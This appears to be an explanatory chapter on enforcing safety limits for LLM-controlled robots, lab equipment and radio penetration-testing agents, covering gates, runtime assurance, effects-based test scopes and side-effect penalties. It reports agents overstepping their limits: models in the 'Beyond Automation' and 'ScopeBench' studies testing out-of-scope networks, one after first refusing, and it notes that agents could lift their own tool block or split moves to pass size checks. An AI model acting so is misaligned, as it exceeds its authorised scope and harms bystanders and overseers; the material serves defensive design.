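Some dangers are hard to express as a numeric limit on one device. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which extracts safety-relevant properties from a plain-language request and then applies fixed rules to them. If a request passes, SafeGate also sets conditions that must hold during the task and conditions that end it. In tests that included 230 benchmark tasks, it accepted significantly fewer defective commands than other methods and still accepted most harmless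 ones. But it may accept a dangerous request if the extraction misses a hazard, such as hot oil in a pan, because the rules check only the extracted properties.

### Six places to put a limit

The same limit can sit in several places between the agent and the outside world. The table starts with the place where software can change the limit most easily.

| Place | Example | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
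| Prompt | Written rules for moving motors | The model breaks the rule |
| Tool wrapper | Code that refuses high-risk tools | Someone changes a setting that lifts the refusal |
| Driver | Control software that checks each device command | It accepts a badly formed command and silently discards it |
| Firmware | A radio that transmits only on regional bands | The owner installs different firmware |
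| Separate safety controller | A unit that stops a robot when a scanner detects a person | Someone reprograms it, or its sensor is wrong |
| Physical part | An attenuator, a fuse or a mechanical stop | Someone removes it or fits the wrong size |

In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying safety rules to an agent at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One put the rules in the prompt, and the other enforced them with a tool wrapper, which is code in the tool server. The agent analyses X-ray data and can move the motors that position equipment. Using a simulated controller, they gave four models 50 scenarios each, designed to produce a dangerous motor command. When the rules were only in the prompt, 15 of 200 dangerous commands got through, including at least one from each model. Nine of the 15 were single moves that were too large. When the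 wrapper enforced the rules, none got through.

The code was bound to refuse whatever its five checks covered, so its zero failures don't show that five checks are enough for a real instrument. The prompt's 15 failures are more informative. At that rate, an agent that attempted one such command a day would get one past the prompt about every two weeks.

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, sets much stricter requirements. Its main standard, IEC 61508, grades systems that act only occasionally by how often they may fail when needed. They may fail at most one time in 10 at the lowest level, one in 100 at the next and one in 1,000 at the third. The prompt's failure rate of 7.5% would meet the limit for the lowest level, but the standard also requires evidence of how engineers designed and tested the system, and nobody can supply that for a paragraph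 of instructions to a language model.

A tool wrapper works only if the agent has no other route to the device. An agent that can open the serial port directly can bypass the wrapper. An agent may also be able to change the settings that restrict it. PromptZero (2026), an open-source agent for the Flipper Zero radio tool, by default blocks other AI programs that connect to it from using high-risk tools. Setting an environment variable to 1 lifts the block, so a coding agent that can edit the file that starts PromptZero could lift the block itself.

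In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a driver-level failure while an agent was running a machine that coats glass with thin layers of metal and carbon in a vacuum. The control software accepted a badly formed command to a power supply, then discarded it without logging anything. The agent had no sign that the supply was still off. A supply that stayed on after a command to switch it off would be worse for anyone nearby.

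The coating machine also has a separate controller for its vacuum system, a dedicated industrial computer. The agent's workstation can monitor the system but not control it. The team has not tested these protections against deliberate attack. Even a dedicated controller can be vulnerable if it accepts new programs. In 2017, attackers loaded their own code onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, helped by a physical key that someone had left in the programming position.

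Firmware is harder to change than a setting, but many owners change it. PromptZero lists modified Flipper firmware as its main target. The official firmware restricts part of the radio to regional bands, and the modified versions remove that restriction.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the classic example of why physical protection is needed. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its maker had relied on software for checks that hardware performed on earlier models. The older Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but on that machine the fault blew fuses instead of harming patients.

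Physical parts adapt poorly to changing conditions. An attenuator weakens every signal by the same amount even after someone opens a window, so the operator has to choose it for the worst case. A sensible design uses physical parts to cap the worst possible harm, a safety controller to handle conditions that change quickly, and a tool wrapper to enforce restrictions such as permitted dates and frequencies.

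### A simple controller that takes over

Refusing the next command does little to protect someone when a machine is already moving towards them. Runtime assurance handles this case with two controllers and a simple monitor. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally operates the machine. The monitor checks the machine's state and switches to a verified backup controller when the machine is close to causing harm.

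*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

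The backup can perform only that one manoeuvre, which makes it much easier to verify than a general autopilot. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea in routine flight. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that that simpler controller could handle.

Runtime assurance suits AI agents because engineers don't have to verify the backup again each time the main controller changes. An operator can replace the model every month and keep the same monitor. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, already works this way. It lets outsiders upload code to control its small robots, and a filter prevents collisions as the code runs, so its staff don't try to prove each program safe.

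The backup must take over while it can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still avoid harm from the present state, and switch to it before that becomes impossible.

If a check acts too early, people may switch it off. The F-16's designers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act with no more than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. People running an agent may be more patient, since an unnecessary stop often only wastes time, but a gate that keeps ruining experiments will tempt them to do the same. Any off switch has to be out of the agent's reach.

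*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, favours another arrangement when a verified controller already exists. The model adjusts the controller's settings within bounds and never commands the motors directly. For example, a model that detects children in the room could lower a robot's top speed but could not raise it above the allowed maximum.

### Slowing down as danger nears

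Switching suddenly to a backup can be rough on equipment and people. A control barrier function instead limits commands gradually, as in the heater rule from *Safe-SDL*. For a robot approaching a person, the simplest version is

permitted approach speed = *a* × (distance − minimum distance)

where *a* sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. With *a* = 1 per second and a minimum of 1 metre, the rule allows 2 metres per second at 3 metres and 0.5 metres per second at 1.5 metres. A robot that always moves at the permitted speed gets from 3 metres to about 1.7 in the first second and 1.3 in the next, and it never quite reaches 1 metre.

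Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general condition. If *h* is the safety margin, the controller must always keep

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, a system that starts with a positive margin then never loses it. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system over the boundary anyway, the same condition brings it back. At 0.8 metres from the person, the example rule gives a permitted approach speed of −0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. Someone should check that there is nobody behind it.

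The example rule assumes the robot can change speed instantly. Real motors apply a force, so a heavy robot needs time to slow down. Suppose it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to the person | Permitted speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance available before the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m/s | 8 m | 4 m |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 2 m |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 m |
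| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.5 m |

At 5 metres, the rule permits a speed at which the robot would hit the person before it could stop. At 3 metres, stopping from the permitted speed would use the whole margin. The robot must therefore also stay below √(2 × braking rate × margin), which is about 2.8 metres per second at 5 metres. Ames and colleagues give a general method for such systems that accounts for both the size of the margin and how fast it is shrinking.

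Sensor error and delay require a larger minimum distance, as in the separation formula for factory robots. For example, if a scanner overstates distance by 0.3 metres, a 1-metre minimum should be raised to at least 1.3 metres.

People also move, so the rule has to limit how fast the robot and a person approach each other. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot could approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second when they are 3 metres apart. Closer than 2.6 metres, it would have to back away.

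### Two radio agents

Barrier functions work on quantities that change smoothly. A forged Wi-Fi message is either sent or not, so radio gates mostly pass, hold or block messages.

*WiFiPenTester*, from January 2026, describes an agent that tests the security of wireless networks. It first listens for nearby networks without transmitting. A language model then ranks them as targets by encryption, signal strength and number of connected devices. The model cannot issue commands. A person chooses the target and must approve any active step, such as forging deauthentication messages so that devices reconnect and reveal login data. Ordinary tools with known settings then carry it out.

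The experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a cheap USB adapter and access points set up for controlled tests. The results are mostly qualitative. The model's choices often agreed with expert judgement, although small changes in the wording or order of the data sometimes altered the ranking. The paper reports that target selection became more accurate and efficient but gives no accuracy rate or time saved.

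The paper says active steps need human approval because they can disrupt other people's devices, but it doesn't measure any effects on bystanders, such as the number of people disconnected or the signal outside the test area. Its sample command for sending forged messages specifies an access point but no particular device, so running it would disconnect everyone using that network.

PromptZero has a simpler control, a `--read-only` startup flag that makes it refuse any tool that writes, transmits or executes, while still allowing scans and queries. A single switch is easy to understand and hard to apply only partially. The flag does not block every transmission, because some kinds of reading emit a signal. For instance, a device that reads a contactless card has to power the card with its own radio field, though only over a few centimetres.

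Without that switch, PromptZero asks for confirmation before high-risk actions. One example request in its documentation is to scan for nearby networks and "deauth the strongest one". The strongest signal could come from the flat next door as easily as from the operator's own router. A gate could protect the neighbour by refusing any address that isn't on a list of the operator's own access points.

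### Safe states compared

When a gate refuses a command or loses contact with the agent, it has to leave the equipment in a safe state. A transmitter is nearly always safe when silent. The main exception is one that other people rely on, such as a repeater carrying an emergency call. Many other machines need time, power and space to stop.

| Equipment | Safe response | What the response depends on |
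|---|---|---|
| Test transmitter | Switch off | A switch that works without the host |
| Robot arm | Brake and hold position | Brakes that lock without power, and a way to free a trapped hand |
| Balancing robot | Crouch, then switch off | A charged battery, working balance control and clear floor |
| Multirotor drone | Land, or end the flight if it leaves its authorised volume | A battery, a known position and somewhere to come down |
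| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle at a safe height | Fuel and clear airspace |
| Heat-producing reaction | Stop adding reagents, keep cooling and stirring | Backup power for the pump and stirrer |
| Toxic gas experiment | Close the supply, keep the fan running | A valve that a spring closes |

Some of these states last only as long as a battery or fuel tank, so circling only gives people time to find a better answer. Others conflict when machines share a room. An emergency button that cuts all power turns off the transmitter and locks the arm, but it also stops the cooling pump and the fan.

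Equipment can remain unsafe after its software responds to a command to abort. On the coating machine that Penkov and colleagues studied, the command returned almost at once but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, so an agent that took the reply to mean the machine was safe would have been wrong during that time. The shutdown could also stall until an operator dismissed a message box. Making equipment safe should never require a person's approval, though starting or resuming an operation may.

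### What a human approver can catch

Approval has to come before the action whenever the effect is fast, as with forged Wi-Fi messages. Even ten seconds can be too short to intervene, as it was in the F-16 incident for an instructor who was trained, fully attentive and already talking to the student by radio.

An approver also needs to see what the action would do to other people. For high-risk actions, PromptZero shows the frequency, modulation and raw data, and accepts a "yes" only after two seconds. The delay may prevent a reflexive keystroke, but the confirmation box doesn't show who is in range. A more useful approval request would include the expected signal strength at the neighbour's wall or, for a robot, where it would stop. A separate program should calculate these, since the agent may get them wrong.

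Evidence on routine approval is discouraging but indirect. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but this does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Hospitals are a closer comparison. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts on their prescribing systems. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, which is partly why clinicians stopped paying attention to them.

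*WiFiPenTester* asks the operator for approval before it switches the adapter to listening mode, before each paid call to the language model, and before it transmits. Only transmitting can disconnect a stranger, but the operator answers all three requests in the same way. An operator who has typed "y" several times to accept a cost of a few cents may type it again without reading the next request.

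No published study appears to measure how often people catch dangerous physical commands from an AI agent. An operator could measure this at its own site by occasionally inserting a fake request that should be refused, with the hardware disconnected, and counting how many the approver lets through. Asking approvers to make fewer, larger decisions would probably help. A person can spend ten minutes on the limits for a whole experiment and let the gate check individual commands. Permissions that cover repeated runs need similar care. In the system at Duke, a person's approval can cover many runs and remain valid in later sessions, so one hasty decision can have effects for weeks.

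### Harm that builds up over many commands

A gate that checks each command separately can pass a long series of individually harmless steps that add up to something dangerous. Suppose an agent adds a reagent to a kilogram of cold mixture in portions of 0.1 moles. Each portion releases 10 kilojoules when it reacts, which warms the mixture by at most 5°C, so a gate with a limit of 10°C per addition would pass it.

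If the mixture is too cold to react, the portions accumulate. After 20 portions, the flask holds 200 kilojoules of unreleased heat, enough to warm it by 100°C if the reaction starts all at once. The gate could prevent this by tracking the amount of unreacted reagent and blocking each new portion until the thermometer shows that the last one has released its heat.

An agent can also get around a limit unintentionally. The gate that Tripathi and colleagues tested blocks any motor move larger than half the available range, but an agent could cover 80% of the range in two moves of 40%, each of which would pass. Splitting a move is a natural response to an error message about its size. Similarly, a radio gate might allow a burst of ten forged messages for a legitimate test, but repeating that burst every minute would keep a network unusable all day.

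A lost reply can lead the agent to repeat a command that has already run. If the connection fails just after the agent sends "add 5 millilitres", the agent cannot know whether the pump ran, and sending the command again may double the dose. The software that Penkov and colleagues used automatically repeats only commands that read something, so the agent has to check the machine's state before retrying any other command.

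Checking each command separately can miss dangers that involve several devices or an earlier session. The gate at Duke checks each laser channel against its own limit but leaves the operator to restrict the combined power of several channels aimed at one point. It also does not check values that a previous script left on the equipment. *PhyAgentOS* notes that checking commands also cannot reveal a stalled program or a broken connection. A robot with permission to move forward may keep going because the command to stop never arrives. Permissions that expire, like those of CBRS base stations, would prevent this.

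To limit totals, the gate needs a running count of energy, material or time on air over a stated period. The count must cover every agent that uses the equipment and persist through restarts, so that a crash doesn't reset it to zero. Where a sensor can measure the total directly, as a gas detector does, the gate should also use that measurement, because it includes leaks and other sources that don't appear in any command.

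## Writing a scope that counts people outside the host

A command gate can enforce only the limits it is given. In a security test, those limits come from the scope, which the client and the tester agree on in writing before work starts. Testers have good habits for writing scopes, but mostly for computer networks, where an action usually affects only the machine it targets.

### How a client authorises a security test

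A penetration tester attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Without permission the same acts would usually be crimes, so the tester and the owner first sign a document called the rules of engagement. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-115, includes a well-known template for this document. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a 2025 template for US government purchases of penetration tests, still lists the guide as a reference.

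The template names the testers, the client's managers and the people who respond to incidents. It sets the hours of testing, the sites the testers may work from, and the equipment and tools they may bring. It identifies the target systems, typically by IP address, and includes an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone. It also covers permitted and forbidden activities, the conditions for halting a test, and the process for resuming it. The test leader and the client's senior management, at least, sign it. Anyone who wants to depart from the rules later needs permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or whoever is in command.

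The guide does cover outsiders. If another company hosts part of the client's network or shares a machine with the client, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Scarfone and colleagues also warn testers against accidentally scanning a neighbouring organisation's wireless devices, and advise locating a device before probing it. For Bluetooth, they recommend active scanning only when the tester is certain the device belongs to the client.

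These warnings concern devices that a tester might connect to by mistake. A careful tester could mention other effects on neighbours in the risk section, but the template has no field for transmit power or the people in range. The guide's advice on planning wireless tests covers how close the building is to a street or other public area, but only because outsiders there might attack the client.

### Why a list of targets fails on a shared channel

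On a wired network, a target list works because a filter can sort packets by address. Wi-Fi messages also carry addresses, so a forged deauthentication message that names the client's access point will not disconnect a neighbour who uses a different one. But the message still takes up time on the channel the two access points share.

Suppose a client rents the fourth floor of an office block, and the tester transmits at 20 dBm on channel 6. If each storey is 3 metres high and each concrete floor absorbs 15 dB, the signal arrives at about −45 dBm one floor away, −66 dBm two floors away and −84 dBm three floors away. Wi-Fi devices have to wait when they detect a signal above −82 dBm, so the test delays devices directly above and below it on four other floors. At the slowest rate on this band, a forged message lasts about 0.43 milliseconds. A tool that sends 500 a second takes about 22% of the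 channel's time from everyone in range, even if every message is addressed to an authorised target.

Software that checks scope automatically tends to have the same gap. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a check on each subdomain, IP address or endpoint that a testing agent discovers. It estimates the probability that the item is in scope and refers doubtful cases to a person. This would help when an agent follows a link to someone else's server, but it would allow all 500 messages a second, because their target is on the list.

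Other physical channels have no addresses. A robot's target may be a bracket on a bench, and no list includes the person reaching across the bench.

### What happens when a language model has to keep to the scope

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 40 penetration testers, matched by experience into 20 pairs. One tester in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model. Each tester had eight hours to find weaknesses in a separate copy of the same company network, which had one zone open to the outside and three internal zones. All the testers received the same entry address and authorised scope.

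| | With a language model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers who reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went outside the scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 |

Four testers account for 87% of the 505 actions. Without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with a model still went outside the scope, compared with 2 of 16 without one. Opportunity may explain part of the difference, since testers who got further into the network came across more systems they were supposed to leave alone. It cannot explain all of it, because the same model working alone made 73 attempts outside the scope without ever getting past the outer zone.

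Some models acted outside their authorised scope. One tester asked for a connection test on two authorised internal networks. The model found a third, which the scope excluded, and tested it without further instruction. In another run, the model refused to test networks outside the documented scope but later tested such networks anyway.

In another case, the model listed possible next steps, and the tester picked one that involved testing an out-of-scope network. The model treated the choice as authorisation and continued on that basis even after recognising that the network was missing from the original scope. Under SP 800-115, a tester cannot extend the scope that way. A better system would keep the signed scope in a file that neither the model nor the tester can edit, and the gate would read its limits from that file. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend technical enforcement, such as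 checking each tool call against the authorised targets.

More formal wording does not seem to substitute for enforcement. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) gave eight models 30 web security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and a formal brief with headed rules of engagement did not consistently improve on a casual message. The tasks were designed to make breaking the scope as tempting as possible, so the models would probably break it less often in ordinary work. More capable models were not always worse at staying within scope. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without restrictions, and stayed within scope twice as often with them.

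In 46 runs, a model used a forbidden action to obtain the secret but then did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw models recognise that they had gone too far and start looking for a permitted route. Reconsidering helps somewhat with data, because the model can decline to use it, but a radio transmission has already reached the neighbours by then.

Both studies are good evidence that a written limit alone does not reliably restrain a language model. They cannshow how often an agent would break a physical limit, because the tests ran on isolated networks where nobody outside could be harmed. Software could also, in principle, have recognised and blocked the target of each forbidden action. A limit in milliwatts might be easier to follow than a list of networks, because it leaves less to interpret. But an agent can break it without knowing, as the agents in Singapore apparently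 did.

### An effects-based scope, field by field

An effects-based scope lists the targets, as before, but also states what may leave the equipment and whom it may reach. It starts with the permitted outputs in physical units: frequency, EIRP and time on air for a radio; speed and force for a robot; and the quantity of each substance for a laboratory. A gate can enforce "at most one milliwatt on 2437 MHz" but not "test the wireless network", which sets no limit.

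The scope should next set a physical boundary where the client's control ends, such as an outer wall, a fence or the outlet of a duct. It also needs a numerical limit on the effects that may cross that boundary, because some usually will. Drone operators draw a buffer for the same reason.

The scope should state who may be inside the boundary. Everyone inside needs to know about the test, and the limits on force or exposure have to suit all of them, including any children. The scope should also name the people just outside, both the nearest and the most vulnerable, because a clinic two floors away may matter more than an accounting office next door.

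Measurements at the boundary show whether the agent's effects are staying inside it. The scope should specify the instrument, its position and the reading that counts as a failure, and the instrument must not rely on the agent's report of what it sent. The test should end if a reading exceeds the limit. It should also end if a reading is missing, because a sensor with a flat battery can't detect a breach.

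SP 800-115 already provides for contacts and for criteria to halt a test. When a test can have physical effects, one of the contacts has to be on site with a switch that works without the host, and has to have the authority to use it without asking the client first.

Neighbours also need notice, because few could trace interference to the test on their own. The notice should describe what they might experience, such as slow Wi-Fi between ten and eleven, and give a phone number for the person who can switch off the test.

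The scope should have a separate field for harm that cannot be undone, such as a missed emergency alarm, an injury or the release of a living organism. This field should list the conditions under which the agent may not act at all, because most limits allow some of what they restrict, and a limit on an average can be met even when one minute is harmful.

### A Wi-Fi test on one floor

Suppose a client on the fourth floor wants an agent to find out whether an attacker can disconnect its staff with forged messages, and whether a visitor on the guest network can reach the office computers. The third floor is a clinic with wireless patient monitors. The clinic's nearest router hangs from its ceiling, about 2 metres from the agent's transmitter, with a concrete floor between them. An accountancy firm occupies the fifth floor.

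The agent can answer much of the first question with receive-only equipment. Access points regularly broadcast their settings, including whether they require protected management frames, which block forged disconnect messages. If the client also wants a demonstration, the agent can attack a spare access point, configured the same way, inside a shielded box.

The second question needs a live connection. The operator sets a single-antenna Wi-Fi adapter to 0 dBm and puts a 30 dB attenuator in its antenna lead, so it radiates about −30 dBm. An access point 2 metres away receives this at about −76 dBm, which it can decode. The clinic's router receives about −91 dBm, which is 9 dB below the level at which it would have to wait before transmitting. Reflections can change these levels, so someone has to measure the signal in the clinic before the test.

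However, the client's access point replies at its normal 20 dBm, and the clinic receives those replies at about −41 dBm even if the agent's transmitter is turned down. The scope therefore also limits how much of the channel the test, including the replies, may occupy.

| Field | Target-only scope | Effects-based scope |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The client's 12 access points | The same 12 |
| Permitted outputs | Scanning and forged disconnections, at any power | On air, ordinary traffic on channel 6 at up to −30 dBm, with replies included in a cap of 1% of the channel; forged messages only in the box |
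| Hours | Saturday morning, when the client's office is empty | Sunday morning, when the clinic is empty too |
| Physical boundary | None | The outer walls, floor and ceiling of the fourth floor |
| People inside | Not stated | Two testers; no visitors or cleaners |
| People just outside | Not stated | The clinic, the accountants, anyone on the stairs |
| Measurement at the edge | None | Receivers in the clinic and on the stairs, with a limit of −90 dBm |
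| Stop conditions | The client's network fails, or a real attack begins | Also a high or missing reading, an unlisted address, or a complaint |
| Person able to stop the work | A contact to telephone | A named tester on the floor, with a switch for the transmitter's power |
| Notice | The client's IT staff | Also both neighbours and the building manager, a week ahead |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Not stated | No transmission while a patient is connected to a monitor |

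The row on hours is easy to get wrong. Scarfone and colleagues sensibly suggest testing when the client is least busy, but a Saturday morning that is quiet for an office may be the clinic's busiest time.

The clinic may also refuse to host a receiver. The operator could then assume that the concrete blocks nothing, cut the power by another 15 dB and hold the antenna within about 70 centimetres of each access point. The effects-based test is slower and needs more equipment. The spare access point also does not show how every laptop on the floor would react to a forged message, though the client can learn more by putting a few of its laptops in the box.

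### Whose consent counts

The client can consent to a test of its own access points and computers. It has less authority over an employee's phone or a visitor's hearing aid, even inside its own office. It cannot consent on behalf of the clinic, and the clinic's manager may not be able to consent to a risk that falls on a patient. A landlord can allow testers on the stairs but cannot authorize tests that affect the tenants' devices.

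SP 800-115 requires the other owner of a shared system to agree to a test in writing. That rule is a good starting point, because a radio channel is also shared. But a shared server has only a few known owners, whereas a radio test could affect anyone who walks past the building with a phone, so an operator who needed everyone's consent could hardly ever transmit.

A scope could forbid any effect on people who have not agreed to the test. Since no radio signal fades to zero, this would have to mean no noticeable effect, and most tests would need cables and shielded rooms. Critics can fairly object that this holds a tester to a stricter standard than the accountants upstairs, whose video calls also slow the clinic's Wi-Fi. Defenders can answer that neighbours tolerate each other's ordinary use because they all benefit from it, and that the clinic gains nothing from a test of someone else's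 network.

Another response is to accept any effect below the legal limit. The operator then does not decide for itself what is acceptable, and the neighbours can look up the rule. But the limits for Wi-Fi mainly protect licensed services, not neighbouring networks.

The last position is to weigh harm against benefit. A test that finds a serious flaw may protect thousands of customers, which could easily outweigh a few minutes of slowdown for the neighbours. But the operator, who gains from the test, would estimate both the harm and the benefit.

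Researchers who design agents face a similar choice, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes two options. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent put its task first and reduce side effects only within a set limit on lost performance. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that an agent should refuse to violate people's negative rights, such as the right not to be injured, and that no other goal should override this refusal.

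The right position depends on the kind of harm. The strict rule suits medical devices and anything that cannot be undone. For brief, reversible effects such as a slightly slower network, a measured limit well below the legal one seems enough. The benefits of a test can justify effects above that limit, but either the people affected should agree to them or a public authority with no stake in the test should decide.

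### Agents that avoid side effects by design

A scope covers only the effects its writer thought of, so researchers have tried to build agents that avoid unnecessary changes in general. The early methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from that reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline state, which represents what would have happened otherwise.

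Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(now, *x*), 0)

*R* ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can reach *x* more easily. If a world has 1,000 possible states and breaking a vase makes 300 of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is about 0.3. Breaking more vases increases the penalty.

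Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*ᵢ is how much of goal *i* the agent could still achieve afterwards. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and an action would reduce the last score to zero. The loss of 6 is a quarter of the total of 24, so with *λ* at 0.67 the penalty lowers the agent's reward by about 0.17.

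The formula penalises gaining options as well as losing them, partly because disabling its off switch gives an agent more options. The extra goals can be random, and in one small simulated world, five of them were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be permanently stuck.

Neither method was designed to protect a neighbour. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and proposes checking for harm to the recipient instead. An agent that disconnects the clinic's Wi-Fi for a minute can do just as much afterwards, so the penalty may be close to zero. The agent would also have to know that the clinic exists. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these measures remain limited to simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state of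 the world.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured a bystander's options directly using empowerment, which is how much a person's next few actions influence where that person ends up. In 400 simulated layouts, an assistant learned to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals nearby. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest rate came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three time steps.

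Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user achieved less. They gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that no correct weighting is known. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, but an agent with a radio cannot know this about people behind a wall.

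Work in 2026 has moved towards practical agents. Designers used to guess the penalty weight *λ*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it during operation to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur, though this does not by itself limit how serious each one is. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on examples of actions they should not take. When a request could refer to more than one contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which one the user meant. An agent choosing between two Wi-Fi networks with similar names would also need to ask.

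### Choosing what to compare with

All these methods depend on a baseline, and each obvious choice can reward strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. A radio agent with this baseline could have a reason to stop a neighbour from replacing an old router.

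If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, that problem goes away, but the agent may undo its own work. In a second example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

The usual remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does. The comparison can miss delayed effects unless the agent also predicts what happens later. The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method failed for this reason in a test where the agent could disable its off switch.

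With physical equipment, doing nothing may be harmful. If a transmitter is already on, sending no command leaves it on, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it run. Attainable utility preservation could even penalize the agent for switching it off, because the method counts any change in what the agent can achieve. A better baseline for hardware would be its safe state, which for a test transmitter is off.

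The baseline also determines whether failing to help counts as harm. Yang and colleagues compared their assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout the bystander began trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. That counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline had been an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box in place would have counted as no loss.

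*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses another candidate baseline that Kosoy suggested in 2021, the result an agent would get if it always handed the decision to a human. This suits a workplace where the agent replaces a person. It protects the neighbours less, because a human tester would disturb them too, and only disturbance beyond that level would count against the agent.

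For the clinic, the natural comparison is its own network with the test equipment switched off. The operator can measure that with a receiver before the test begins, without predicting what anyone would otherwise have done.

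## Who pays when a bystander is harmed

Some tests will harm bystanders no matter how carefully they are scoped. A court may then have to decide whether the injured person bears the cost or can recover it from whoever ran, built or ordered the system. Operators who expect to pay for harm have a reason to buy shielding beforehand, so liability rules also affect how often harm occurs.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's radio stations

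In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described people who, while serving a paying customer, harm others who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing and rabbits from one estate that overrun the next. A better contract between the business and its customer cannot solve this, because the injured person is not a party to it. He thought the most obvious remedy was a tax on the harmful activity, with direct control for complex cases such as town planning. A tax on radio interference would give an operator a reason to turn the power down.

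Ronald Coase challenged this approach in a 1959 article about the FCC, as *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) explains. The US government assigned frequencies through hearings, and the Supreme Court had defended strict control on the grounds that stations would otherwise interfere with each other. Coase replied that land and labour are also scarce, yet people buy and sell them. If stations held clear, tradable rights, one could pay another to reduce its power, change its hours or move its transmitter. Coase thought the aim should be to get the most value from radio, which may mean tolerating some interference.

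The FCC began auctioning frequencies in 1994, an idea experts had ridiculed, and had collected $52.6 billion by the end of 2008. The licences it sold came with many conditions, so buyers got less than the ownership Coase had in mind.

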